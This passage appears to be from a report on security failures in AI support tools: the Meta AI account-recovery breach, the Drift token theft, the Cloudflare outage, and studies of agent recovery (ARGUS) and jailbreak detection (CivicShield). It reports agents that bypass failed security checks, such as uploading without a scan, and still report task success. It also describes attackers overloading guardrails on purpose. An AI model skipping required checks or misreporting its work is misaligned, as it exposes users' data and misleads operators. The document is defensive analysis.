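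This hurt people who were locked out, including those whose accounts the attackers had just taken. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that some victims said they had no way to escalate their problem to a human. Jane Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, told Reuters that it took 5 to 10 minutes to get her account back, but few victims have her expertise or contacts. Meta says that its automated support agents raised the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30% in 2025. It gave no absolute number, so outsiders cannot compare that benefit with the 20,225 people affected by the breach. The figure does suggest that switching off every recovery tool would have left many hacking victims stuck.

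Meta's fix may not have worked immediately. Stone announced on Monday 1 June that the company had resolved the issue, but Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reported further takeovers after that, including one of Wong's accounts that had two-factor authentication turned on. Users of a Telegram channel claimed that Meta had only removed the button that opened the chat, and that the function behind it still accepted requests from software. Nobody has confirmed this, and it conflicts with Meta's letter. Some of the alarm may also have come from the cleanup, since Stone had warned that users might receive password reset notices. Even so, operators can easily make the mistake the channel's users described. An attacker who knows the address of the underlying function can keep calling it after the button is hidden, unless the server enforces the restriction.

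Meta's decision to keep its other entry points open is harder to judge. On 5 June it was still reviewing similar recovery flows across its platforms, so it couldn't yet be sure that the address check worked everywhere else. It would have been safer to suspend password resets in all its AI support tools until the review was finished, and leave everything else on. That would have delayed some honest users for a few days or weeks, which seems worth it given that a failed check had just exposed up to 20,225 accounts. In September 2026 Meta's product page still listed password resets and help regaining an account among the assistant's functions, but had no update on the Instagram recovery tool.

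### How an intruder used Drift's connections

Drift is a chat window that companies add to their websites, mainly for marketing. It connects to other systems, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. In this case, the connections used OAuth tokens, strings of characters that a program presents instead of a password. Anyone who copies a token can use the connection until somebody revokes the token.

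Salesloft hired Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, to investigate, and posted the findings in its *Trust Center*, a page for security notices. Between March and June 2025, the intruder got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-storage service, downloaded code and added a guest user. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud environment, which held the tokens for customers' connections. With these tokens, the intruder could read customers' data as if the requests came from Drift.

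From 8 to 18 August, the intruder copied records from customers' Salesforce systems, including support cases, user records and sales opportunities, mainly to find more credentials, such as passwords and access keys for cloud services. People paste credentials into support cases when asking for help. One chatbot supplier's stolen tokens could therefore lead to break-ins at systems that had no connection to the chatbot.

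| Date in 2025 | Event | Drift on customers' websites |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | The intrusion begins, by Mandiant's later dating | On |
| 8–18 August | The intruder copies Salesforce data | On |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens | On |
| 28 August | Salesforce disconnects Salesloft's other products as well | On |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline at 6 a.m. Eastern time | Off |
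| 7 September | Salesloft's other products regain their Salesforce connection | Off |
| 16 September | Drift returns with chat and reports, but without some connections | On |

The Drift OAuth token theft affected hundreds of organizations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft Takes Drift Offline After OAuth Token Theft Hits Hundreds of Organizations* (2025). Mitchell (2025), in *The SalesLoft Drift Chatbot Is Set to Go Offline*, names Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler among the victims, all of which sell security products. ChatbotBuilder's *Drift Shutdown* puts the total at more than 700, but "hundreds" is the safer figure because ChatbotBuilder is a rival that was trying to win over Drift's customers.

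Salesloft initially told customers, incorrectly, that the breach did not affect anyone who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce. Salesforce Ben's *Salesloft Takes Drift Offline to Build Security Following Hack Targeting Salesforce Customers* reports that Google's threat researchers then found that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift Email. The software company Elastic had received no notice that it was affected, but it checked anyway and found that Drift Email had exposed one of its email accounts. By early September, Salesloft was advising customers to treat every Drift connection, and all related data, as potentially compromised.

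### What the Drift shutdown cost

When Salesloft took Drift offline, the code that customers had installed on their websites stopped loading the chat window. Related products such as Drift Email stopped working too. Visitors with questions had to find a form or a phone number, or leave. Companies that used Drift to greet potential buyers lost some of those contacts without knowing who they were.

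The only estimate of this loss comes from ChatbotBuilder, which advertises a cost of $2.3 million for one week without chat, but its own example gives about $43,000. The example assumes a website with 10,000 visitors a month, of whom 2.35% leave their details without a chatbot and 4.2% with one. One in five of those people becomes a customer worth $5,000. The chatbot then adds about $185,000 a month, so $2.3 million is closer to the loss for a whole year. Even the $43,000 is probably too high, since it assumes that the chatbot causes the entire difference and that nobody who misses the chat window uses the contact form instead.

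By comparison, Salesloft's separate sales platform kept running in a reduced mode during the same incident. Salesforce disconnected it as a precaution on 28 August, according to Pingoru's *Salesloft incident* (2025), a copy of Salesloft's status log. Salesloft says there was no sign of malicious activity on the platform. Users could still phone and e-mail their contacts, book meetings and import new names from a file. Several AI agents, including one that researches companies and one that personalizes e-mails, kept working with data from the last synchronization. But new activity no longer reached Salesforce, and sales forecasts were out of date or unavailable.

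The reduced mode lasted ten days. Dynatrace's *Salesloft Drift incident*, a customer's account, confirms that Salesloft had announced the reconnection by 7 September. Salesloft then had to go through the mismatched records with each customer before synchronization could resume. An operator planning a reduced mode should also plan for this repair work, especially if an assistant keeps acting on old data. It could, for example, email a buyer about a cancelled order as if the order were still active.

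### Which functions had to go

The harm at Meta came from the assistant's ability to send a password reset link to an unverified address. Answering ordinary questions didn't cause the harm there or at Salesloft. Meta found the cause on the day it discovered the breach, so it could remove that ability and keep functions that don't require it, such as explaining why a post was removed.

Drift's chat window could also work without most of its connections, as Salesloft showed on 16 September when it restored the chat first and left some of the connections for later. Why didn't Salesloft run Drift this way from 20 August, when it first revoked the tokens, instead of taking everything offline two weeks later?

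When Salesloft revoked the tokens on 20 August, it asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. This meant issuing new tokens to the systems that ran the chatbot, the same ones from which the intruder had taken the old tokens. Salesloft saw no sign of further malicious activity at the time. But Mandiant later dated the end of the intrusion to 5 September, the day Drift went offline, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that the intruder had created at least one new user account early that month. Follow-up activity through the account was limited, but its creation suggests that the intruder wanted a way back in after losing the tokens.

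A chat-only Drift would also have carried some of this risk. Its code runs on all its customers' websites, so an intruder who could change it might have attacked visitors to those sites. Mandiant's published summary mentions theft of code and secrets but no such tampering, though nobody could rule it out in late August.

The earlier condition for a reduced service, that *d*/*B* + *r* must be less than one, explains the difference between the two cases. Once Meta had removed the reset function, it had good reason to think that *r*, the share of the harm still possible, was small. Salesloft could not estimate *r* for Drift because it didn't know which parts of the system the intruder controlled. If the intruder could change the chatbot's code, *r* might have been close to one even with every connection cut.

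### The case for shutting down first, and the case against

Those who favor shutting down first can point to the early estimates of the Drift breach, which were badly wrong. An operator that restricts only the parts it knows are compromised may miss others, as Salesloft did when it first left out Drift Email. An outage is temporary, whereas the theft of a customer's passwords can't be undone. Stopping the service also makes it easier to replace credentials and inspect the system without the intruder changing it. Salesloft gave a similar reason, calling the shutdown the fastest path to restoring full functionality.

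The case can be put as a comparison of daily costs. Let *D* be the cost of keeping the service off for one more day, *q* the chance that an intruder uses the reduced service to cause serious harm that day, and *H* the size of that harm. Keeping the service off is cheaper as long as

$$qH > D$$

For the website in ChatbotBuilder's example, *D* is about $6,000. If another data theft would cost the site's owner a million dollars, a figure chosen for illustration, shutting down is cheaper when the daily chance of such a theft is above 0.6%. Few investigators could have promised a lower chance shortly after learning that an intruder had taken Drift's code and tokens. As they check systems and replace credentials, *q* falls, and reopening eventually becomes cheaper than staying offline.

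However, shutting down a chatbot often does not stop an intruder from using what they have already taken. The copied tokens gave direct access to Salesforce, so blocking their use required revoking them, not turning off the chat window. Some customers had also connected Drift to other services with keys that they managed themselves, and Salesloft told them to revoke those keys at the other service. A customer that only waited for the Drift shutdown could have left the intruder with a working key. The known theft of Salesforce data had also ended on 18 August, before the first revocation and 18 days before the shutdown, so the shutdown prevented none of it.

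A full shutdown also disrupts every customer over a risk that may affect only some of them. Dynatrace disabled Drift in its own systems as soon as it learned of the incident, and other customers could have made the same choice. A company that used the chatbot only to answer questions about its products might reasonably have kept it. This objection is weaker because customers didn't know enough to choose. Salesloft and Google had far more information than any of them, and even Salesloft had been wrong about who was affected. Visitors to the customers' websites also had no say in whether the chatbot stayed on.

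For a service that people urgently need, *D* can be much larger than lost sales. Someone locked out of an account while a thief writes to her friends can't wait eleven days, and a complete shutdown of account support leaves her without help unless staff can take over. Attackers could also fake signs of a breach to force an outage. Both are reasons to require good evidence of a breach before shutting down, such as stolen credentials or an unknown user account, rather than a burst of flagged messages.

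On balance, Salesloft was right to take Drift offline, and probably should have done so sooner. It had good evidence that an intruder was in the chatbot's own systems, and it could not reliably tell how far the intruder had reached. It announced the shutdown on 2 September and carried it out three days later. The notice gave customers time to put up a contact form, but it also told the intruder roughly when access would end. Salesloft should first have revoked every token and key at once, without asking customers to reconnect, because that would have stopped the known theft and kept the chat window working while it decided what to do about the rest.

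Meta had no comparable reason to shut everything down. It knew which check had failed, and nothing suggested that attackers had entered the systems behind the assistant. If Meta had discovered that the attackers could also change the assistant's code or read its stored credentials, the case for a full shutdown would have been stronger, even though many more people would have lost help.

An operator that shuts down also has to decide what it must know before it reopens. Mandiant's investigation ran from 26 August to 30 September, and waiting for it to end would have kept Drift offline for two more weeks. Salesloft instead reopened Drift after replacing credentials, improving its logs and restricting permissions inside its systems, and it restored the connections step by step. It seems sensible to reopen once there is good evidence that the intruder can no longer get in, even if the operator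 doesn't yet know everything the intruder did.

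## When the security check fails: the Cloudflare outage and tests of agent recovery

On 18 November 2025, a large part of the web became unreachable because a bot-detection component at Cloudflare could not load its own configuration file. Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for about a fifth of all websites. Semafor's *Cloudflare outage takes down large parts of the internet* (2025) lists the AI chatbots ChatGPT and Claude among the services that went down. Meta and Salesloft had each decided what to switch off, but nobody chose this outage, and nobody had attacked Cloudflare. Its software had no planned response to a broken security check, so it blocked visitors.

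### How a bot detector stopped the traffic

A request to one of these sites first reaches Cloudflare's proxy, a program between the visitor and the site that runs several security checks. One check uses a machine-learning model to score how likely the request is to have come from a bot rather than a person, and site owners use the score to block unwanted bots. According to the account Cloudflare published the same day (Cloudflare, 2025), the model reads a file listing the traits to examine. Cloudflare makes a new file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network because operators of malicious bots change their methods quickly.

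At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database behind this file. A query then returned many traits more than once, and the file, which normally had about 60 entries, grew past 200, the most the proxy could load. The newer version of the proxy had no code for handling the error, so it crashed and visitors saw an error page. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero. On that version, sites with rules against bots blocked many real people, while sites that did not use the score were unaffected.

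The older proxy's fault is harder to notice because the sites' rules treated the zero as a real score. A broken check in a support bot can go unnoticed for the same reason if the bot's software replaces a missing detector score with a number. The bot fails open if that number is zero and fails closed if it is the maximum.

Cloudflare's engineers first suspected a distributed denial-of-service attack. The network kept recovering and failing again because only part of the database had the new permissions, so every five minutes it received either a good file or a bad one. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, also happened to go down at the same time. A fault in a security check can therefore produce a service-level risk signal, and an operator that responds by tightening its other checks would make the outage worse. Engineers put an older file back, and most traffic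 was flowing again by 14:30. All systems were working by 17:06.

OpenAI (2025) reports errors on the websites of ChatGPT, its video service Sora and its developer platform from about 11:30 to 14:40 UTC, and blames an unnamed network provider. Its phone apps kept working, as did its API, which other companies' software uses to call its models. A retailer whose support bot used the API would still have had a model, but customers could not have reached the chat window if the retailer's own site depended on Cloudflare. Mistral AI's *Le Chat can't be accessed (Cloudflare outage)* records an 85-minute interruption to the company's assistant. Companies also build customer-service chatbots on a platform from CM.com, whose product page, *Conversational AI Cloud*, advertises 24-hour support. The outage stopped requests to that platform on and off for about three hours.

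Two other Cloudflare products handled the outage better. Email Security lost access to a source of data on senders' reputations but kept delivering mail, with less accurate spam detection. Cloudflare saw no critical effect on customers. Access, which checks people's identity before they open a company's internal applications, showed an error page to most people who tried to log in and let those already logged in continue. None of the people it turned away reached an application. In effect, Email Security failed open and Access failed closed. Both defaults seem right, because some extra spam does little harm and a stranger inside a company's payroll system could do a lot.

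### Customers who bypassed the filter

Krebs on Security (2025) reports that several Cloudflare customers moved their websites off the service during the outage so that visitors could reach them. Those sites stayed online but lost Cloudflare's filtering. Aaron Turner, who teaches at the security research firm IANS, estimated that several well-known sites had bypassed Cloudflare for about eight hours. He added that an attacker could see the change in a site's public address records. One company he was working with had logged far more traffic than usual and was still trying to identify the malicious part.

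The article reports no confirmed break-in, so nobody knows what harm, if any, these decisions caused. Even so, staff had chosen to fail open under pressure, and for whole websites at once. Nicole Scott of the security company Replica Cyber recommended that companies find out which protections people had turned off, who had approved it, and whether the emergency changes were still in place.

Other customers could not change their settings, because that required logging in to Cloudflare's control panel. The login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's own test for telling people from bots, which was also down. An operator that wants to override a broken check during an incident needs a way to do so that does not depend on that check.

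### Failing open, closed or stale

Cloudflare's December repair plan, *Code Orange* (2025), identifies two points where better defaults would probably have prevented the outage for customers. When the bot detector could not read the new file, it should have fallen back on tested default values. When the detector crashed, the proxy should have let requests through with a default classification. At worst, Cloudflare would have lost the most recent adjustments to its bot detection. Cloudflare also acknowledges in the plan that its own security systems slowed the repair by keeping staff from the tools they needed.

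Cloudflare had a second outage on 5 December, which lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles. Cloudflare (2025) explains that its engineers were protecting customers against a newly disclosed weakness in React, a widely used programming framework, and wanted to turn off an internal testing tool that got in the way. They used a kill switch that had worked many times before, but they had never applied it to a rule of that type, and doing so triggered an old bug in the proxy. Anthropic's *Claude.ai is unavailable* (2025) records an interruption at the same time, which ended after an "upstream provider" made a repair. The notice does not name Cloudflare, but the times match. A switch that removes a support bot's refund tool should also be tested in advance, because using it may otherwise take down the whole chat.

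After the second outage, Cloudflare announced that its systems would fail open when a configuration file was corrupt. They would log the error, then return to a known good state or pass traffic without a score. Some services would probably let the customer choose between failing open and failing closed. In May 2026 Cloudflare reported that the work was complete and described a slightly different order of steps. The software first tries the last configuration that worked, which the company calls failing stale. It fails open or closed only if there is none, and Cloudflare reviewed each case by asking whether reduced service is better than no service. Bot detection now fails open. Cloudflare also releases most configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if errors rise, so a bad file should reach only a small share of traffic.

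Failing stale suits a support bot's injection detector well, because if today's update is corrupt, yesterday's version will catch almost the same attacks. But it only helps against bad updates, not when the detector has crashed or responds too slowly.

Cloudflare's decision to fail open is reasonable for a bot score, since a bot that gets past it may still meet other defenses. A shop that relies on the score to stop criminals from trying stolen passwords may disagree, which is a good reason to let customers choose. The fault also came from inside Cloudflare, and outsiders could not easily have caused it, so failing open did not give them a way to switch off the check. An assistant's detector is more exposed because it has to read whatever an attacker writes.

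### When an agent works around a failed check

Cloudflare's proxy follows fixed rules after an error. An agent, meaning an assistant that plans its own steps and calls tools to carry them out, may instead try another way to finish its task that may skip the check. So even if the operator intended the check to fail closed, the agent can make it fail open. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens.

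In the main example, an agent has to upload a report to an outside service. It is instructed to scan the report for sensitive information, confirm that it has authorization, and then upload the file, but the scanner is unavailable. The agent could use a second scanner or stop. It could also call an upload tool directly, which would give the user what she asked for but might send confidential data to an outsider.

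An attacker can cause this without injecting any instruction, by making the check fail for a while. For example, a program the attacker controls could use up a request quota it shares with the scanner. The agent's instructions and tools don't change, so there is nothing for a prompt injection detector to find.

Ma and colleagues wrote twelve task templates, four in each of three areas. File tasks required the agent to save a copy of the original before changing or deleting anything, uploads required a scan and an authorization, and database queries required a check of what the user was allowed to see. Seven models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba attempted every template under three conditions: with no faults, with faults in random places, and with faults aimed at the protective check. There were 756 runs in total. The researchers judged each run by the contents of the files, the uploads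 that arrived and the queries the database executed, and ignored the agent's description of what it had done.

| Condition | Runs that ended normally | Ran without the required protection | Lost protection after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 251 | 33.5% | None |
| Random faults | 247 | 37.2% | 9 (3.6%) |
| Faults aimed at the check | 249 | 49.4% | 41 (16.5%) |

Faults aimed at the security check were more than four times as damaging as random faults. Part of the difference is because random faults hit the check less often, but an attacker would also target the check. Of the 50 runs that lost protection after a fault, 39 still completed the task. An operator that monitors only task success would count those 39 as good results.

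The first row of the table is at least as worrying as the others because in 84 of 251 runs, the agent acted without the protection even though nothing had gone wrong. In each of the other two rows, losses of protection that did not follow a fault also occurred in about a third of runs. Faults therefore added to an existing problem, which an operator cannot solve just by making its scanner more reliable.

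The effect of aimed faults varied widely by model. Compared with healthy runs, they raised the share of unprotected runs by 58 percentage points for Qwen Plus, 28 for GPT-4o mini and 22 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek Flash kept its protection in all 36 of its runs with aimed faults. GPT-4.1 mini also never lost protection after a fault, but it skipped the checks from the start in 25 of 36 runs and completed no task safely. Across the three task areas, protection was lost after an aimed fault in 22% of runs for database queries, 18% for uploads and 10% for file tasks.

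Ma and colleagues ran another 1,296 tests on four models, varying the number of failures, the wording of the error message, and whether the agent could verify the check's status through a cryptographic signature. The wording made little difference. Agents lost protection in 43 of 143 runs when the message reported a failure and in 48 of 142 when it gave the status as unknown. Signed evidence helped DeepSeek Flash, whose losses under unknown status fell from 6 in 36 runs to none, but it did not help GPT-4o mini. In 68 runs, the agent continued to plan unprotected operations after a genuine signature had confirmed that the check had not succeeded.

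DeepSeek V4 Pro lost protection in 7 of 36 runs when the check could fail once, and in 20 of 36 when it could fail three times in a row. Qwen Plus showed no such pattern, because it usually gave up on the check after the first failure. With either model, operators need software outside the model to stop the assistant if the scan fails, because an instruction in the prompt is not a security control.

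### How ARGUS keeps the conditions in force

Ma and colleagues built such software, called ARGUS, which sits between the agent and its tools. The agent can change how it does a task, but the result must meet the same conditions, so an upload needs a successful scan and a valid authorization whichever tool performs it.

The first of its three parts keeps these obligations apart from the agent's plan. The operator writes them into a contract *P* that the agent cannot edit. When the agent proposes an action *a<sub>t</sub>* in the current state *s<sub>t</sub>*, ARGUS looks up the obligations *O* that apply and compares them with the trusted evidence *E<sub>t</sub>* collected so far. The obligations still outstanding are

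$$U_t = \{\, o \in O(P, a_t, s_t) \mid \neg\,\text{Valid}(o, E_t, s_t) \,\}$$

The action can go ahead only when this set is empty. Each piece of evidence counts only for what it describes. For example, a scan covers a specific user, file location, exact content and destination, so changing a single word in the report invalidates the scan. A call to the scanner counts as evidence only if the scan succeeds. If the scanner breaks after the agent has obtained its authorization, the authorization remains valid and only the scan is missing, so the agent doesn't have to start again.

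Alternative routes go to the second part, which tests them before any real changes are made. The agent submits a list of steps, and ARGUS runs them on copies of the files and the evidence. It uses an empty database to check whether database queries ask only for permitted data. After each step, it updates the copies and checks the obligations for the next one. Suppose the agent has to edit a file and the backup service is down. A plan to copy the file and then edit it passes. Editing the file first fails, even though the plan has the same two operations and also leaves a backup file, because the backup no longer holds the original text. ARGUS gives each plan that passes a single-use identifier, valid only for the state in which the plan was tested.

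The third part checks the conditions again when the agent acts. If a relevant file or permission has changed since the test, ARGUS rejects the plan as out of date. Otherwise it repeats the test and then verifies the obligations immediately before every step. Ordinary tool calls go through the same control, so an agent can't avoid the checks by abandoning its plan and calling the upload tool directly. If a step fails, ARGUS stops the remaining steps and reports that the plan is partly complete. Meta's password tool lacked a working control of this kind.

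### Blocking compared with assisted recovery

Stopping unsafe actions is only useful to customers if the assistant can still finish safe ones. Ma and colleagues compared three configurations in 864 runs with four models. In the first, nothing restrained the agent. In the second, ARGUS blocked unsafe actions and returned a generic message. The third blocked the same actions but also gave the agent trusted guidance on how to recover. The agents had the same tools in all three, including legitimate alternatives to the security check. In half the runs, the first three calls to that check failed.

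All 97 losses of protection occurred in the unrestrained configuration, and none occurred in the 576 runs with enforcement. A working gate in front of every sensitive tool should produce this result, but it is little evidence of how useful the assistant remains. Completion figures are a better measure of that. With faults present, GPT-4o mini finished the task safely in 9 of 35 runs under plain blocking and in 21 of 33 with guidance. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. The improvement for GPT-4o mini could still be chance, since its confidence interval reaches zero. DeepSeek V4 Pro finished nearly every run under plain blocking, which left little room for guidance to help, and Qwen Plus improved only slightly.

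Plan testing, the elaborate part of ARGUS, contributed less than one might expect. ARGUS accepted only 23 tested plans across the experiment, and agents executed 21 of them. Ma and colleagues attribute the gain to enforced limits together with useful guidance, rather than to plan testing alone. This is encouraging for operators with small budgets, who could copy the guidance without building a simulator. When a support bot's refund fails because a check is down, an error message of "refund blocked" is less useful than one explaining that the payment needs confirmation from the account holder and that the bot can request a code for the phone number on file.

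Even with guidance, GPT-4o mini failed to finish safely in 12 of 33 runs, so customers in such cases will still need help from staff.

Another test covered permissions that change while the agent is recovering. It used 448 scripted cases, with no language model choosing the steps, and added payments to the three earlier areas. In one case, a fee rose from 20 to 21 after approval. The new fee was still within the permitted limit, but ARGUS required a new approval because the old one was for a different payment. In 112 cases, the agent's authority had expired, the operator had withdrawn or changed it, or the service for confirming it was unavailable. The original version of ARGUS relied on the authority it had recorded earlier and allowed all 112 operations. A version that rechecked the authority immediately before acting rejected all 112 and still let legitimate recoveries finish.

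These numbers may not hold for a live service. The experiments ran on local test systems with twelve templates and no customers, and each model had only about 36 runs per condition. Several of the models date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger ones may skip fewer checks. The team that designed the tests also designed the defense. Most importantly, the agents always had a safe alternative, such as another way to make a backup, whereas many companies have only one scanner. If that scanner fails, guidance cannot provide another, and the agent should stop.

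ARGUS also protects only the tools that the operator connects to it, and only if the operator has written the right obligations. An upload tool that someone forgets to register remains unprotected. The finding that agents drop protections and still report success appeared in all three areas and in several models, so it seems more likely to hold elsewhere than the exact percentages do.

### Which actions should wait for the check

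*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can deliberately overload guardrails built on language models. They can exploit this whether the assistant allows or blocks actions by default when the check fails. An operator can reduce this problem by setting the default for each action instead of for the whole assistant. An attacker who overloads the guardrail then neither gets a refund nor causes an outage for everyone.

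The retailer from the earlier examples can compare the average cost of each option. With the detector down, it has no alerts, so the only probability it can use is the overall share of attacks, one conversation in a thousand. If an attack does 500 euros of harm, failing open costs on average 0.50 euros per conversation. Blocking everyone costs about 10 euros per conversation and taking the refund tool away from everyone costs about 2, so failing open is cheapest for the service as a whole.

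The answer changes for the 500 conversations a day in which customers ask for a refund, if all 10 attacks are among them. Failing open then costs 10 euros per conversation, while holding the refund until the detector is back costs about 2.50. The retailer should therefore keep the chat open and hold the payments, which cuts the daily cost from 5,000 euros to about 1,230. Its software can do this without a detector by stopping the refund when the bot calls the tool. If attackers broke the detector on purpose, attacks will probably be more common than usual while it is down, which makes holding payments even more valuable.

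An action should fail closed when its harm is hard to undo and no other control backs up the check. It may fail open when a mistake would be small or easy to reverse.

| Check that is down | May continue | Must wait |
|---|---|---|
| Support bot's injection detector | Explaining the returns policy, showing a logged-in customer her own order | Refunds, changes of address |
| Support bot's identity check | General questions | Anything that shows or changes an account |
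| Compliance assistant's scan for hidden instructions | Finding the relevant rule and showing the clause beside it | Giving a verdict, recording an approval |
| Compliance assistant's check of who may read a file | Questions about published regulations | Opening client documents |

Identity and permission checks should almost always fail closed. Attacks are rare, so a retailer that loses its detector for an hour is exposed to only a few, but without an identity check it cannot tell the account holder from anyone else. At Meta, that check in effect failed open for 44 days. Failing stale is also unsafe for permissions, as the 112 outdated authorizations showed. Although a day-old detector is nearly as good as a current one, a day-old permission may belong to an employee who has since left.

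If a customer asks for a refund while the detector is down, the support bot should tell her that it has recorded the request and will process it later. It can still tell her when the parcel arrived and whether she is within the return period. If she is locked out of her account and the identity check is down, the bot should pass her to a clerk.

A compliance assistant should withhold its verdict when the security check fails. If a bank's assistant receives a supplier's contract while the scan for hidden instructions is down, it can still look up the bank's rule on data storage and display it next to the supplier's clause, since a lawyer can read both texts herself. It should not report that the clause meets the rule, and the approval system should reject any entry from the assistant until the scan has succeeded on that exact version of the contract. A corrected version from the supplier needs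 its own scan. If the bank must sign before the scanner is working again, a lawyer has to review the contract without the assistant's verdict.

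## Flagging, restricting or blocking: the CivicShield chatbot design

Even with a working detector, an operator has to decide how much one alert should affect the rest of a conversation. *CivicShield* (Patil, March 2026), a design for government chatbots, proposes that the chatbot answer a message that only one check finds suspicious and log it for later review. The chatbot should refuse only when several detections support each other, so most alerts change nothing the user can see. In a simulation, this rule cut the share of harmless cases counted as false positives from 13.8% to 2.9%, but it also let 312 of the 522 detected attacks reach the model.

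### How CivicShield scores a conversation

CivicShield has seven layers, and Patil simulated the second through fifth. The first limits what each session may access. The sixth has several models check a risky answer, and the seventh brings in staff.

Layer 2 undoes disguises such as digits in place of letters, then searches each message for 20 known attack phrasings. Layer 3 compares the message's meaning with two sets of 15 sample sentences, one of attacks and one of ordinary requests to a government office. It also measures how far the message departs from the conversation so far. If a message resembles legitimate talk about security, such as a report of identity theft, more than it resembles an attack, layer 3 drops the flag.

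Layer 4 keeps a risk score *r* between 0 and 1 for the whole session. Each message changes it by

$$\Delta r = 0.4\,\delta\alpha + 0.15\,x + 0.2\,e + 0.03\,m$$

Here δ is the drift in topic and α is layer 3's measure of how much the message resembles an attack. The value of *x* is 1 if the message shows signs of manipulation and 0 if it doesn't, *e* measures escalation, and *m* counts the signs of manipulation so far. If α is below 0.1, the software halves any increase in the score. A harmless message with α below 0.05 lowers the score by 0.03. The session enters closer monitoring when the score is above 0.5 and a state of alert when it is above 0.7.

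A first sign of manipulation therefore usually adds at least 0.18 to the score, and six harmless messages bring it back down. A second sign adds at least 0.21 because *m* has grown. Layer 4 also tracks a trust level from 0 to 4, which drops by 2 after a sign of manipulation and regains 0.5 with each harmless message.

Layer 5 takes six measurements of the conversation, including its length and its highest attack score. It raises an alarm if any of them is more than two standard deviations above the average for harmless conversations.

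If no layer detects a message, it passes. If only layer 3 detects it, the system flags it. The chatbot then answers, the other models check the answer, and staff read the conversation later. The system blocks a message when layers 2 and 3 both detect it, when layer 3 has detected two messages in the same conversation, or when *r* is above 0.5. After blocking a message, the chatbot still offers to transfer the user to a clerk or help them rephrase.

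Requiring a second detection can spare many honest users. At the earlier error rate of 1% per message, about 10% of harmless ten-message conversations would contain at least one false detection, but only about 0.4% would contain two or more. In practice, the errors will cluster in certain conversations, such as reports of scam e-mails.

### What the lower false-positive rate gives up

Patil ran 1,436 scenarios through the four layers. They include two public collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and 450 prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Patil wrote most of the others, including all the attacks that unfold over several messages. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

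| Type of case | Total | Passed | Flagged | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in a single message | 626 | 192 | 312 | 122 |
| Attack over several messages | 90 | 2 | 0 | 88 |
| Harmless single message | 570 | 492 | 78 | 0 |
| Harmless conversation | 150 | 129 | 0 | 21 |

CivicShield flagged or blocked 72.9% of attacks and 13.8% of harmless cases. It blocked 29.3% of attacks and 2.9% of harmless cases. When comparing CivicShield with other systems, Patil pairs the 72.9% detection rate, which counts both flags and blocks, with the 2.9% false-positive rate, which counts only blocks.

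Answering flagged messages saved 78 harmless users from being refused but let 312 attacks continue. All 312 were single messages, so there was no earlier message to corroborate the detection. Counting those that went undetected as well, four in five single-message attacks would have reached the model.

The 2.9% also averages two very different results. The system blocked none of the 570 harmless single messages but 21 of the 150 harmless conversations, or 14%. The graduated response did not help in those conversations, because every detection led to a block. Most support chats run to several messages, so 14% is the more relevant figure, and it is far above Patil's target of under 3%. Ordinary customers would probably be blocked less often, because 40% of the test conversations contained security-related messages meant to provoke false alarms.

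Layer 5 raised the alarm in 16 of those 21 conversations. Its design makes this likely. If each of the six measurements independently followed a bell curve, about 13% of harmless conversations would exceed at least one limit. Patil also set the limits using the same 150 conversations, so the false alarm rate could be higher on new ones. Patil expects this layer to raise false alarms for people with unusual phrasing, such as non-native speakers and users with cognitive disabilities. These are often the people a public service most needs to avoid turning away.

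The written blocking rule does not mention layer 5, yet the results look as if that layer's alarms counted as corroboration. The system blocked 16.8% of the HarmBench requests, exactly the share that layer 5 detected, although layer 2 detected none of them. An operator who implemented the rule as written would probably block no HarmBench requests, and would also block fewer harmless conversations.

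Suppose the retailer from the earlier examples got the same rates on its 10,000 daily conversations, 10 of them attacks. It would block about 290 harmless customers a day, compared with 1,370 if it blocked every conversation detected as an attack. Staff would have to read about 1,090 flagged conversations a day, four of them attacks. At two minutes each, this would take 36 hours.

At the earlier prices of 10 euros per blocked customer and 500 per successful attack, blocking every detection costs about 15,100 euros a day. Patil's rule costs about 6,400 if the review stops no flagged attacks, which is more than the 5,000 euros the attacks would cost with no detector. If reviewers stopped every flagged attack in time, the cost would fall to about 4,300 euros, excluding their wages. The retailer could get the same result without reviewers by giving every detected conversation the reduced service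 without refunds. The amounts are only illustrative because the test cases don't resemble a shop's traffic, but they show that a mild response to most alerts is not enough when the remaining blocks still affect too many honest customers.

### How far to trust the simulation

Patil, the sole author of CivicShield, tested it only in simulation, without any agency's traffic. The system caught 70% of Patil's own imitations of JailbreakBench attacks but only 47% of the actual JailbreakBench attacks. It caught all ten requests about malware and hacking but only two of ten about harassment, because layer 3's sample attacks mostly concern hacking. A polite lie about a missing parcel would resemble those samples even less. Most of the test attacks also ask for harmful text, whereas a thief in a support chat wants money or access to an account.

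CivicShield did better on gradual attacks, detecting all 70 that escalated step by step or drifted slowly toward a forbidden subject. On average, it detected the escalating attacks after about five of twelve messages and the drifting ones after about twelve of twenty-one, before the harmful request. This is good evidence that a score for the whole session can detect attacks that checks on single messages miss, though Patil wrote both the attacks and the rules that caught them.

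Patil did not test human review or the check by several models. The result depends heavily on both, because nothing else stops a flagged attack from succeeding. In a small pilot, Patil sent 30 undetected attacks to TinyLlama, a very small language model, which complied with 26. From this, Patil estimates that 23.5% of all attacks would succeed, assuming every flagged attack is stopped. If the untested layers stopped no flagged attacks and the model complied with them just as often, the figure would be about 61%. The true rate should be lower than 61%, because a current model would refuse many more of these requests and flagged attacks tend to be more blatant than undetected ones.

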